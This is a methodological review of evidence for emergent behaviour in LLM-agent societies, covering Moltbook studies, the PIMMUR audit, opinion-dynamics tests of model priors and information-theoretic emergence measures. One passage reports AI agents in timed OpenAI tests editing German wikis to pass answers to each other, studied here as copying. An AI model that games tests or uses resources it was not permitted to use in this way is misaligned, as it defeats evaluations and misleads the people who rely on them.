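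However, irregular timing is weak evidence of a human. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and decides by itself whether to post, with probability $q$ each time. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is then $\sqrt{1-q}$, which is below 0.5 only if the agent posts more than three times out of four. A fully autonomous agent that posts half the time it wakes would have a coefficient of 0.71 and would not count as autonomous under the 0.5 threshold. An analysis also has to exclude outages, which can raise the coefficient much further. For example, twenty gaps of 4 hours and one of 44 hours give a coefficient of 1.4.

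Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active long-lasting agents had irregular timing, although their median gaps were under four minutes and they were evidently automated. (These figures include comments, whereas Li used only posts.)

Li's main check on the method is a shutdown after a security breach, when owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first. But this conflicts with Li's explanation elsewhere for a rise in regular posting after the restart, which is that scheduled agents needed no reconfiguring and resumed before their owners re-engaged.

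The dates are also doubtful. Li describes a 44-hour shutdown, but the start and end times in the paper are nearly 68 hours apart. That interval includes all of 2 February, and Li and colleagues counted about 164,000 comments and replies from that day. As Li acknowledges, there was also no set of posts known to be human-prompted or autonomous, so the method's error rate is unknown.

Even a perfect classification would show only where a theme started. In Smallville, Park and colleagues planted the news of Sam's candidacy in one character, and it spread to others through conversation. Similarly, agents could have spread Crustafarianism to one another even if a person invented it. About 91% of the content on the viral themes was in new posts rather than replies. Agents may have read about a theme and then posted about it, or many owners and agents may have introduced it separately.

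### Shallow conversations, and the right comparison

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, studied 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments from nine days. They describe both an "emergent society" and an "illusion of sociality", and they give much better evidence for the illusion.

The evidence for an emergent society is largely keyword counts, such as 99,952 mentions of governance and 99,379 of the economy. Agents that never interacted could produce such counts, because their language models learned from text written by people with governments and economies. Zhang, Mei and colleagues leave open whether the agents were coordinating around shared beliefs or repeating patterns from their training.

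In an analysis of who replied to whom, 88.8% of comments responded directly to a post rather than to another comment, and no conversation went more than four replies deep. Only 4.1% of the links between agents were reciprocal. Slightly more than half of all comments were exact duplicates, and 13.7% of agents showed signs of coordination, such as numbered names or identical posts. One message for creating a cryptocurrency token appeared 2,411 times under 136 names. If one person controls all 136 agents, they are not 136 independent observations.

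Activity also rose during North American and European business hours. Agents do not sleep, so this presumably reflects their owners' schedules, which would make agents active at the same time even if they did not interact.

A reciprocity of 4.1% is low compared with human networks, where it is usually above 20%, but this comparison does not show what non-interacting agents would do. In Ning Li's data, 22,620 agents had 68,207 links, of which 1.09% were reciprocal. By a rough calculation, if the same number of links connected agents at random, only about 0.013% would be reciprocal, so the observed rate is about 80 times the rate expected by chance.

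Random links are too easy a baseline, though, because very active agents will often link to each other by chance. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, used a stricter one. They randomly rewired the 161,320 links among 17,417 agents, keeping the number of links that each agent sent and received. Almost as many agents remained connected in one large network, so that feature follows from activity levels alone. Moltbook had fewer groups of three agents with reciprocal links than the rewired networks, but stronger clustering and separation into communities.

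The stronger clustering, too, could arise without influence between agents. Ning Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between agents happened through new posts with few upvotes. Agents that wake at the same time see the same new posts and comment on them, which can create clusters even if no agent reads another's comments. A better baseline would swap comments only between agents that were active within the same few minutes.

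### Regularities that look human

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, reached a more positive conclusion from a much larger dataset, with about 4.2 million posts, 19.6 million comments and 184,909 active agents between 27 January and 6 October. They left out posts flooded by spam, which made up only 0.8% of posts but held about half of the stored comments. In what remained, they found several statistical regularities known from human platforms:

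- Most posts received few comments and a few received enormous numbers. For large discussions, the exponent describing this distribution was 2.22, compared with about 1.7 to 1.9 on Reddit.
- The growth of a discussion slowed roughly in inverse proportion to the post's age, as on Twitter.
- Direct replies grew in proportion to the size of the discussion, as on Reddit. Upvotes did not. They grew as the size of the discussion to the power 0.79, whereas on Reddit the exponent is about 1.

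De Marzo, Marin and Garcia suggest that these patterns come from agents following majorities and favouring popular content. Their data do not test this explanation, and independent agents could produce some of the same patterns. Comments can be distributed very unequally because some posts are longer or more visible than others. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 17% of posts with ten words or fewer received any engagement, compared with 85% of those with 500 or more. If every agent separately prefers long posts, a few posts will attract most of the comments.

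The slowing of discussions is even less informative. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia measured the average growth in a post's total number of comments, $N(t)$, over each half-hour step $\Delta t$:

$$\gamma(t) = \left\langle \frac{N(t)}{N(t-\Delta t)} \right\rangle - 1$$

Suppose comments arrive at a constant rate $r$, so that $N(t) = rt$. Then $\gamma(t) = \Delta t/(t - \Delta t)$, which for older posts is close to $\Delta t/t$. The measure falls in inverse proportion to the post's age even though attention has not faded. Attention on Moltbook clearly does fade, since most posts go quiet within hours, but an exponent near −1 is not evidence that it fades for the same reasons as among people.

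The upvotes are harder to explain away, because agents that were simply reluctant to vote would cast fewer votes in discussions of every size, and the exponent would still be 1. The researchers also ruled out downvotes, the author's standing, early saturation of votes and contentious content as explanations, but they do not identify the cause.

### When the record shows what each agent could see

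A different incident provides better evidence of influence outside the laboratory. In May and June 2026, AI agents taking timed tests run by OpenAI found they could edit a few small German wikis and used them to pass answers to one another. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) reconstructed the page and the list of recent edits available to each agent before it wrote, which let them separate copying from the model's own tendencies.

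They studied 17 choices between two ways of writing the same thing, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round of a test. If a share $s$ of the examples already on the page uses form A, the probability that the next agent also uses A is

$$P(A \mid s) = \mu_A + (1 - \mu_A - \mu_B)\,s$$

Here $\mu_A$ is the chance of writing A when the page shows only B, and $\mu_B$ is the chance of writing B when the page shows only A. If agents ignored the page, the two would add up to 1 and $s$ would make no difference. They added up to 0.28 on average for typographic habits, such as capital letters, and to only 0.09 for names coined on the wiki. The coined names are the most convincing evidence of the page's influence, because a language model is unlikely to have learned them in training.

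The same study shows that a little influence between agents can produce an unequal distribution. In a simulation, each arriving agent either created a page or picked one at random from the last 100 edits. Each edit put a page back on the list, making other agents more likely to choose it. With only this influence, 8.4% of pages had at least ten visitors, compared with 9.7% on the real wiki.

Some of the shared wording could still have another explanation. Agents writing on the same page were often working on the same task, which may have led each of them separately to the same number format or choice of word.

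## Checking whether the outcome was supplied in advance

A simulation can pass a comparison with non-interacting agents even if the researcher imposed the outcome. Suppose every prompt tells the agents to keep talking until they all use the same word. They settle on one word when they can exchange messages, but not when the researcher blocks the messages. The comparison correctly shows that agreement depends on interaction, but the agents sought agreement because the prompt told them to.

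An outcome can be supplied in three ways before a run begins. The code or environment may force it, the prompts may include instructions to produce it, or the language model may have learned it in training. Researchers can check code and prompts by reading them, if the authors publish them. They need experiments to check whether the outcome comes from training data.

### Code that forces the outcome

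In a simulated town with a single café, agents who eat out will all meet there, whatever they think of one another. One way to test whether the setup produced a pattern like this is to replace the agents with ones that ignore each other and choose at random among the permitted actions. If the pattern still appears, the original agents' decisions were not necessary to produce it.

Modellers can also be wrong about which part of their own code matters. *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* (Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes two ways this happens. One is an error, where the program doesn't do what its developer believes it does. For example, standard computer arithmetic gives 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 as slightly less than zero. If simulated households move out when their savings fall below zero, a household that has 0.6 and spends 0.4 and then 0.2 will move out, even though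 its savings should be exactly zero.

With an artefact, the code does what the developer intended, but the developer misunderstands what causes the result. Galán and colleagues separate a model's core assumptions, which matter for its purpose, from accessory assumptions, which are there only so the program can run. An artefact is a significant result that comes from an accessory assumption the developer wrongly considers unimportant. In their example, a result appears on a grid of squares but not on a grid of hexagons, so a developer who had tried only squares would attribute it to the agents' rules.

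The order in which agents act can cause the same problem. In 1992, Nowak and May published a simulation in which players on a grid played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. After each round, every player adopted the strategy of the highest scorer in its neighbourhood. Cooperators and defectors both survived indefinitely in striking patterns, and another researcher took this as evidence that territory favours cooperation.

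In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, Huberman and Glance pointed out that all the players in Nowak and May's simulation changed strategy at the same instant, as if following a global clock, which real social systems rarely have. They reran the simulation on a 99 by 99 grid of cooperators with one defector in the middle. They got the same intricate pattern as Nowak and May when everyone updated together, but when players updated one at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations.

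Nowak and colleagues replied that their essential results also hold in continuous time, on irregular layouts, and when the highest scorer does not always win. So the order of updating decided the outcome in the case Huberman and Glance ran, but it may not in general.

An artefact can arise without being imposed. Cooperation on the synchronised grid arose from players affecting one another, and nobody had written it into the rules. If Huberman and Glance are right, the mistake was to explain cooperation by the interaction between neighbours alone, when it also required all players to update at the same time.

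To find artefacts, Galán and colleagues recommend keeping the core assumptions and changing the accessory ones, such as the order of decisions, the structure of the grid or the random-number generator. They also suggest running extreme cases with a known result and rewriting the model in another programming language.

### Prompts that ask for it and models that recognise it

The largest check on simulations with language models is an audit by Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The PIMMUR Principles*. It covers 576 studies from 350 papers that appeared between December 2022 and May 2026. The name comes from the initials of six principles:

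| Principle | What a study needs in order to pass | Share passing |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have at least one kind of individual attribute, such as demographics, values or a role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | One agent's output reaches another, directly or through the environment | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents act more than once and keep information between rounds | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Fewer than three of six language models find steering in the prompts | 46.7% |
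| Unawareness | Fewer than three of six language models can identify the experiment | 37.7% |
| Realism | The authors compare their results with data on people | 36.1% |

These shares leave out studies that did not report the relevant information. Of the 576 studies, 91.1% (about 525) failed at least one principle, and 14 passed all six. The other 37 or so presumably failed none but had information missing. The 91.1% figure overstates the problem for claims of emergence, because it includes studies that failed only on realism. Almost two-thirds failed on realism, but a simulation's outcome can be emergent even if nobody has compared it with data on people.

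The principle of minimal control covers prompts. Zhou and colleagues count an instruction as a violation if the simulation would still run without it but the reported phenomenon would plausibly disappear. In a simulation of rumours, "interact with neighbors" is a necessary instruction, but telling agents to act sceptically is not. Whether an instruction is a violation also depends on the research question. Making most agents selfish would be a violation in a general study of how groups share resources, but not in a study of how selfish people share them.

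This is a good test for anyone reading a prompt, but the audit applied it only roughly. Six language models read the prompts from 576 simulations and judged whether they contained steering, but nobody reran the simulations without the instructions. The models disagreed widely, with GPT-5.6 finding steering in 72% of the studies and Gemini 3.7 in 27%. On 33 simulations that people also judged, agreement between model and human was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.49. The paper's abstract reports that 50.6% of prompts imposed constraints that "pre-determined the outcome". Because that figure averages such different judgments, it is only a loose estimate of how many prompts steer their agents, and steering need not determine the outcome.

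The unawareness test addresses one form of the training-data problem. Language models are trained on text about famous experiments, so an agent may recognise the experiment it is in and reproduce the known result. Zhou and colleagues gave six models the original instructions from a set of studies and asked them to name each experiment and the social phenomenon behind it. Three models judged the answers. The six models were right in 65.2% of cases. They recognised about 84% of the studies based on strategic games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only 25% of those on open-ended agent societies.

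An agent that can name an experiment when asked may not think about it during a run or behave differently because of it. But Zhou and colleagues have some direct evidence that agents can do so. In one simulation of friendships and enmities, agents cited the relevant theory in their reasoning while deciding how to treat one another. Critics have raised a similar objection to experiments in which agents settle on a shared word.

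In a pilot review of 39 papers, older models recognised the experiment in 50.8% of cases. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the problem gets worse as models improve. That is plausible, but the figures for older and newer models come from different sets of studies, so newer models may not account for the whole increase.

One proposed remedy is to use language models trained only on old texts. Texts written no later than 1950 could not describe Schelling's checkerboard model, but they would still describe segregated cities. The restriction therefore keeps the experiment out of the training data, but not necessarily the outcome.

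### Five experiments run again

Zhou and colleagues also reproduced five published simulations, first as designed and then with the suspected faults removed.

| Experiment | Main change | Original result | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | No instruction to show confirmation bias | 56% of agents believe the story | 33% believe it |
| Social balance | Agents infer who is friend or enemy from conversation | 61% of groups balanced | 34% balanced |
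| Telephone game | No instruction to be accurate | Message changes slowly | Message changes faster |
| Herd effect | Agents hear others' views in a discussion instead of reading a tally | Agents often switch answers | They switch less, and in some settings the effect vanishes |
| Growth of a social network | Agents meet and talk instead of reading friend counts | A few agents have very many friends | The same |

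The fake-news experiment is the most convincing because the change is so small. The original prompt told agents that people often show confirmation bias and that they should show "a similar tendency". Without this instruction, the share of believers fell by 23 percentage points. On average, a third of the agents still believed the story, so the instruction explains much of the result but not all.

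The social-balance result is harder to interpret. Three people are in balance if they are all friends, if two friends share an enemy, or if all three are enemies. In the original design, the program told agents who liked whom. In the new one, agents had to work out who liked whom from a discussion. Balance may have fallen because the agents no longer recognised the theory, or because they could not tell who their friends were. Zhou and colleagues also introduced the changes separately. Making the agents interact had almost no effect, giving them different profiles lowered the balanced share by 14 points, and hiding the purpose of the experiment lowered it by 26.

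In the telephone game, 15 agents pass a message along a chain. Zhou and colleagues report that agents without the accuracy instruction distorted the message significantly faster than the original agents, and that they did not differ significantly from agents told to be as inaccurate as possible. But the estimated difference was larger in the second comparison (a coefficient of 0.044, compared with 0.011 in the first) and much less precise. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that agents without the accuracy instruction are as inaccurate as agents told to be inaccurate.

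The abstract of *The PIMMUR Principles* describes reported phenomena that "often vanish or reverse". In these figures, four of the five results became weaker, one stayed the same and none clearly reversed. The five studies were chosen partly because each had broken the rule on steering or the rule on recognition, so they don't show how often such faults change results in general.

### Which of these principles emergence needs

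The six principles address two claims, that an outcome is emergent and that it resembles human society. Interaction and minimal control are necessary for the first claim and match the two halves of the definition of an emergent outcome. Unawareness also matters for the first claim when a model might be repeating a result from its training data.

Profile, memory and realism mostly concern resemblance to people. Schelling's households are almost uniform, differing only in their group and position. They remember nothing, and he did not test his results against a real city. The segregation on his board is still emergent. Zhou and colleagues accept this and exclude traditional agent-based models from the scope of their principles.

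The principles also omit much of what is needed to support a claim of emergence, including repeated runs, a measure chosen in advance and a non-interacting baseline. An earlier version of the audit, from January 2026, checked for other faults and passed *Generative Agents*, although the paper's population results come from a single run without such a baseline.

### Measuring how much agents influence one another

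Even if a prompt is neutral and no model recognises it, the opinions that the language model already holds can still impose the outcome. To address this, Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, measures how strongly agents respond to each other and how much a group's final opinion depends on where it started.

For the first, Yang showed an agent one neighbour's opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, varied that opinion and recorded the agent's reply. The influence $\gamma$ is the slope of the reply against the neighbour's opinion. If raising the neighbour's opinion from 20 to 80 raises the agent's reply from 44 to 53, then $\gamma$ is 9/60, or 0.15. The value of $\gamma$ is 0 if the agent ignores its neighbour and 1 if it copies the neighbour's opinion.

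The five main models differed clearly, and rewording the prompt made little difference. The models also responded about as strongly to an impersonal number as to a neighbour's opinion, so $\gamma$ measures how an agent responds to evidence from any source, not a specifically social tendency.

Yang then measured how far an agent's view shifted towards that of a group that argued in ordinary text, and ran discussions among six agents to see whether their views converged.

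| Model | Influence of one neighbour (number) | Influence of a group (text) | Spread of opinions after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |

One-to-one influence wrongly predicted which societies would agree most. DeepSeek's agents responded most to a single neighbour but stayed divided as a group, while agents from the two models that responded least reached near-agreement. Group influence predicted all five outcomes. Agents in the same two societies also ended up with closer opinions than those in the other three when Yang changed the network, increased the group to ten agents or started from lopsided opinions.

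Across 16 models, including 11 with public weights, group influence had a correlation of −0.70 with the final spread, which accounts for about half of the variation between models. One model, Mixtral 8x22B, responded strongly to a group in the test but stayed divided in discussion.

The reversal reflects more than the change from one neighbour to many, because the one-to-one test used numbers and the group test used text. When a single neighbour gave an argument instead of a number, GPT-5.5's $\gamma$ rose from 0.18 to 0.35 and DeepSeek's fell from 0.43 to 0.27, so their order reversed even without a group. When Yang kept to numbers but went from one neighbour to five, the influence on Claude and GPT-5.5 roughly tripled.

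Yang goes further and argues that the results count against every model of opinion in which neighbours' influences simply add up. In such a model, an agent that responds to one neighbour must respond at least as much to several who agree. However, this argument holds only if both tests use the same kind of message, and the negative relation between the two measures was not statistically significant over 15 models (p = 0.07).

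Either way, anyone who wants to predict a group's behavior from tests of its members should test them with the kind and number of messages they will meet in the simulation. Other researchers could also copy how Yang handles failed calls to the language model. Yang repeats them and discards the run if they keep failing, because if the program kept the agent's old opinion after a failed call, a technical fault would look like stubbornness.

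### Starting the same group from different opinions

The second measurement tests for imposed consensus. A researcher runs the same group many times from different starting opinions and plots the final average against the initial average. If the agents only average their views, a group that starts higher should finish higher. If the language model's bias pulls every agent toward one opinion, the final average should hardly depend on the initial one.

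Let $m_0$ be the group's initial average, $p$ the model's prior, meaning the opinion it gives when asked alone, and $\kappa$ the total pull of that prior. In Yang's model, the final average is

$$m^* = (1-\kappa)\,m_0 + \kappa p$$

Suppose the prior is 71 and the pull $\kappa$ is 0.4. A group that starts at 20 ends at 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 71 = 40.4, and a group that starts at 80 ends at 76.4. The starts are 60 points apart and the ends are 36 apart, so the slope is 36/60 = 0.6, which is $1-\kappa$.

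The pull could be 0.4 because, in every round, each agent gives a weight of 0.5 to its neighbours, 0.3 to its own starting opinion and 0.2 to the prior. Listening to neighbours only passes opinions around, so the final average depends on the other two weights. The starting opinions make up 0.6 of their total and the prior makes up 0.4. In general, the pull is $\kappa = \eta/(1-\gamma)$, where $\eta$ is the weight on the prior in each round and $\gamma$ is the weight on neighbours.

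A slope near 0 means the group ends in the same place wherever it starts. The most likely reason is the model's prior, especially if agents give the same answer when asked alone. But one well-informed agent could also produce this result by persuading all the others of the truth every time.

Agents that never interact and never change their minds give a slope of 1, so a slope near 1 with no overall shift is weaker evidence of averaging than Yang takes it to be. For example, two agents that start at 10 and 30 have an average of 20 whether they both move to 20 or ignore each other. A slope near 1 supports a claim of emergent consensus only if the opinions also moved closer together, and by more than they did in a baseline without interaction.

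The slope may also depend on the length of the run. The formula assumes that agents stay attached to their starting opinions, but Yang found that Claude's and GPT-5.5's agents were attached mainly to their most recent ones. In that case the prior's influence grows with every round. With a pull of 0.1 per round, the slope would be about 0.66 after four rounds and 0.12 after twenty, so a short run can make a group look more independent of its model than it is.

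To rule out an effect of the scale itself, Yang tried the test on three facts with numerical answers, including the percentage of the Earth's surface that is water (about 71). If agents discuss whether the Earth is flat, their prior is close to 0, and opinions might gather there only because the scale ends. A pull towards 71 would have to raise opinions that start at 15 and lower those that start at 90.

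| Model | Water on Earth (71) | Water in the body (60) | Oxygen in the air (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The figures are slopes, each averaged over three repetitions. Qwen's groups ended at the model's own answer every time, while Gemini's groups stayed close to where they started. The choice of model could therefore determine whether a researcher running this experiment finds a consensus fixed in advance or one that depends on the group.

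*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) also found a strong pull from the model. The study fitted several standard equations to discussions among agents on networks. Adding a pull towards an opinion specific to the model and topic reduced the error in predicting the group's average by up to 88%. The prompts restated each agent's initial opinion whenever it wrote a post, so some of the agents' stubbornness may have come from the prompt.

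A quicker check is whether a group's opinions leave their starting range in a single run. Averaging alone can't take them outside that range, so something else must be influencing the group. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that groups built on some model families do leave it, drawn toward an opinion inside the model that differs from their starting opinions.

### Consensus on the truth, tested again

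Yang applied the slope test to a well-known result from *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023). In that study, ten agents running on a version of GPT-3.5 started with different personas and opinions, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and exchanged tweets in pairs for 100 steps. All 15 topics, such as whether global warming is a hoax, had a known answer.

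The groups moved towards the truth. The average opinion went from 0 to −1.33 when the statement under discussion was false, and to 0.52 when it was true. In one run, all ten agents started strongly convinced that global warming was a hoax and ended with an average of −1.3, whereas averaging their opinions would have left them at +2.

Yang ran new groups on six issues with four newer models and measured how far each group's average shifted, on the scale from 0 to 100:

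| Issue | DeepSeek | Claude | GPT-5.5 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four debatable issues (largest shift) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Vaccines are harmful | −6.5 | −28.3 | −26.6 | −0.4 |
| The Earth is flat | −18.4 | −46.2 | −46.1 | −0.2 |

For the debatable issues (remote work, social media, nuclear power and the safety of genetically modified food), the table ignores the direction of the shift. On the flat Earth, Claude's groups had a slope of −0.07, which implies a pull of about 1. Their average started at about 48 and the model's own answer was about 2, so the formula predicts a shift of −46, almost exactly what happened. Yang counts DeepSeek's result on vaccines as averaging, but this is less clear than Yang suggests, because the margin of error (1.8 either way) excludes zero.

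Chuang and colleagues ran a non-interacting control, in which each agent reported its opinion ten times without hearing from anyone. Those opinions also tended to drift towards the truth, and Chuang and colleagues attributed the consensus to a bias in the language model, not to the conversation. They had no debatable topics, and they named this as a limitation. Yang's conclusion that they had mixed up two mechanisms, averaging on debatable claims and the model's prior on settled facts, is therefore a little unfair. Yang's runs used other models and mostly other topics, so they extend the original finding more than they correct it, by showing that the bias depends on the model and seems to be confined to settled facts.

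Chuang and colleagues' other main result is an example of an outcome requested by the prompt. They told some agents to believe only information that supported their views and to "completely dismiss" anything that contradicted them. Opinions then stayed fragmented, as in older models with a confirmation-bias rule. The standard deviation of opinions was 1.49 at the start. Without the instruction, it fell to 0.60 for false statements and 0.66 for true ones. With the instruction, it ended at 1.24 and 1.52, so the groups mostly kept the disagreement the researchers gave them.

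Yang found the same with two communities that started with opposing opinions. Without a confirmation-bias instruction, agents on all five models closed about half of the gap or more. With the instruction, the gap stayed within 10% of its original size. In a separate test, none of the models moved away from a hostile neighbour's opinion, which two groups would have to do to drive each other apart.

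## Measuring whether the whole carries information that its parts do not

A researcher has to rerun the simulation to compare a population with non-interacting agents or to test whether a prompt steers it. Some researchers have proposed scores that need only a record of what each agent did at each step. Most of these scores are based on the idea that a population is more than a collection of agents if its overall state helps predict the future in a way that no single agent's state does.

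### Mutual information

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Its usual unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. Suppose an agent picks word A or word B by tossing a coin. If a second agent always copies it, seeing the first agent's word removes all uncertainty about the second's, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the second agent tosses its own coin, the mutual information is 0. If it copies nine times out of ten and otherwise picks the other word, the figure is 0.53 bits. In general,

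$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

where $p(x,y)$ is the probability that $X$ has the value $x$ and $Y$ the value $y$. The measure detects any statistical dependence, including one that comes only from a shared news item.

### Subtracting what each agent predicts

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, apply this to a population that changes over time. They take a system-level variable $V$, such as the share of agents using word A, and measure how well its present value predicts its next one. They then subtract what each agent's present state $X^j$ predicts about that next value:

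$$\Psi = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_j I(X^j_t;V_{t+1})$$

If $\Psi$ is above zero, $V$ is called causally emergent. When the data come from observation alone, "causal" here means only that the present helps predict the future.

The simplest example uses parity. Two agents each hold a 0 or a 1, and the parity is even if they match and odd if they differ. At every step both agents take new random values that preserve the parity. For example, agents that hold 0 and 1 will next hold either 0 and 1 or 1 and 0. The parity predicts its own next value perfectly, which gives 1 bit of information. Knowing only one agent's value does not help predict the next parity, because the other agent is equally likely to hold either value. The score is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and all of it is synergy, information that the agents' states give only when taken together.

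Now suppose that the two agents always copy each other and keep the same value throughout a run, 0 in half of the runs and 1 in the other half. The shared value predicts its own future perfectly, which gives 1 bit, but so does each agent's value, so the score is 1 − 2 = −1 bit. With 100 such agents, the score would be −99 bits, even though the agents are fully coordinated.

The reason is that the subtraction counts shared information once for every agent that has it. Let $R$ be what either of two agents reveals about the future of $V$ on its own, $U_1$ and $U_2$ what only one of them reveals, and $S$ the synergy. The present value of $V$ is calculated from the agents' states, so it can predict at most $R + U_1 + U_2 + S$. The formula subtracts $R + U_1$ for one agent and $R + U_2$ for the other, which leaves

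$$\Psi \le S - R$$

A positive score therefore guarantees some synergy, and Rosas and colleagues prove that this holds for larger groups too. A negative score is inconclusive because it could come from agents that merely copy each other, or from a group with 1 bit of synergy and 2 bits of redundancy.

But synergy does not require interaction. Suppose two agents each pick a 0 or a 1 at random and keep it for ever, ignoring each other. Their parity also persists, and neither agent's value alone gives any information about it, so the score is again 1 bit. Even the total of their values gives a positive score. The total is 0, 1 or 2 and never changes, so its current value provides 1.5 bits of information about its future value, while each agent's value provides only half a bit.

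| Two agents | System-level variable | Predicts itself | Sum over agents | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random values, parity persists | Parity | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always copy each other, value persists | Shared value | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Ignore each other, each keeps its value | Parity | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ignore each other, each keeps its value | Total | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Using the score as evidence of interaction therefore requires comparing it with the score of a non-interacting baseline. The last two rows also show that the result depends on the system-level variable, another reason to choose that variable in advance.

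A positive score also does not identify the mechanism. In the parity example, the agents might watch each other and adjust, or the simulation's code might draw both values together and enforce the parity. The score would be 1 bit in both cases, even though the code imposes the parity in the second.

Rosas and colleagues tried the measure on two standard examples. In the Game of Life, they placed two self-sustaining shapes facing each other on a board of 225 cells and used the types of shape present as the system-level variable. The score over 1,000 steps was 0.58 bits. They also simulated flocks of ten birds, using the flock's centre as the variable. The score was positive only when the birds had a moderate tendency to avoid each other. With no avoidance, the birds circled in a tight group and the score was negative.

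### Adding back what the agents share

*Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct the negative scores. When all $n$ agents share information about the future of $V$, the original formula subtracts it $n$ times. The simplest version of the correction estimates this shared information and adds it back $n-1$ times.

For flocks with no avoidance, the correction raised the average score from −1.39 to 0.66. For recordings of six real schools of ten fish, it raised the average from −0.01 to 0.98. Sas and colleagues describe the movement of flocks with strong avoidance as almost random, yet these flocks scored about 0.34 before the correction and hardly changed after it. A positive score for nearly independent birds is less surprising given the case of the two agents that ignore each other.

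The correction removes the penalty for agreement but does not reward agreement. For two agents that copy each other, it adds 1 bit to a score of −1, and for 100 agents it adds 99 to −99, so the corrected score is 0 in both cases. Neither version would give a positive score to a population that settles on a shared word by copying.

Researchers also have not agreed on how to measure shared information. Sas and colleagues use the smallest amount of information that any single agent provides. In the last row of the table, each agent provides half a bit about the total, so this method counts half a bit as shared even though the agents' values are unrelated. The correction then raises the score from 0.5 to 1. Some of the increase for the fish could have the same cause.

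### Hoel's causal emergence

Erik Hoel and his co-authors introduced a different measure in 2013, also called causal emergence. It compares how definite an effect the present state has on the next in two descriptions of the same system, a detailed one and one that groups some states together.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, illustrate it with four states, which could be four price levels in a simulated market. If the price is at one of the three low levels, it moves at random to one of those three, possibly the same one. If it is at the high level, it stays there.

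The measure uses effective information, which Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, defines by imagining that someone sets the system to each of its $n$ states equally often and observes what follows. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, and $q_j$ is the average of those probabilities over all starting states, then

$$EI = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\,\log_2\frac{p_{ij}}{q_j}$$

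In the market, every $q_j$ is 1/4. Each low price contributes $\log_2(4/3)$, or 0.415 bits, and the high price contributes $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits. The average is (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4 = 0.81 bits. If we describe the price only as "low" or "high", each state always leads to itself, and the effective information is 1 bit. The cruder description scores higher because it leaves out the random movement among the low prices.

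This gain depends on how often one imagines setting each state. The high price is set in a quarter of the trials in the detailed description, but in half of them in the grouped one. If the detailed description also uses the high price in half of the trials, and each low price in a sixth, it too scores 1 bit. If the grouped description keeps the original weights, it scores 0.81 bits. Rosas and colleagues point out that grouping cannot increase mutual information when the weights stay the same.

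Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, criticise these equal weights as an artificial addition to the system under study. They also object to how the method treats grouped states that have different effects. By analogy, if the two components of total cholesterol have opposite effects on heart disease, the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which component rises. Hoel's method fixes the mixture by averaging over the grouped states equally, which they call ad hoc. The second objection does not affect the market example, where all three low prices have the same effects, but it does affect another of Hoel's examples, in which seven grouped states lead to different places. Eberhardt and Lee say that these problems do not refute the theory.

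Effective information can also vary widely with how the variables are grouped. In a network of four on-off variables that Yuan and colleagues describe, it is 1.15 bits before grouping, 1.55 under one grouping and 0.18 under another. The method also needs the probability of every transition, and Rosas and colleagues object that this includes transitions the system may never make in practice. A hundred agents that each choose between two words have about $10^{30}$ possible joint states, too many to test one by one.

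Hoel and a colleague answered the objection that causal emergence depends on one particular measure. In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), they tested more than a dozen measures of causation on a model system. All of them showed causal emergence when the system's transitions were uncertain enough, and effective information was the most conservative.

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) nevertheless replaces effective information, both because of its background assumptions, such as the equal weights, and because the original theory picked out only one level of description. The revised theory tracks how much each successive grouping adds. One version of its new score is effective information divided by $\log_2 n$, the largest value effective information can take. In the market, this score rises from 0.81/2, or 0.41, to 1.

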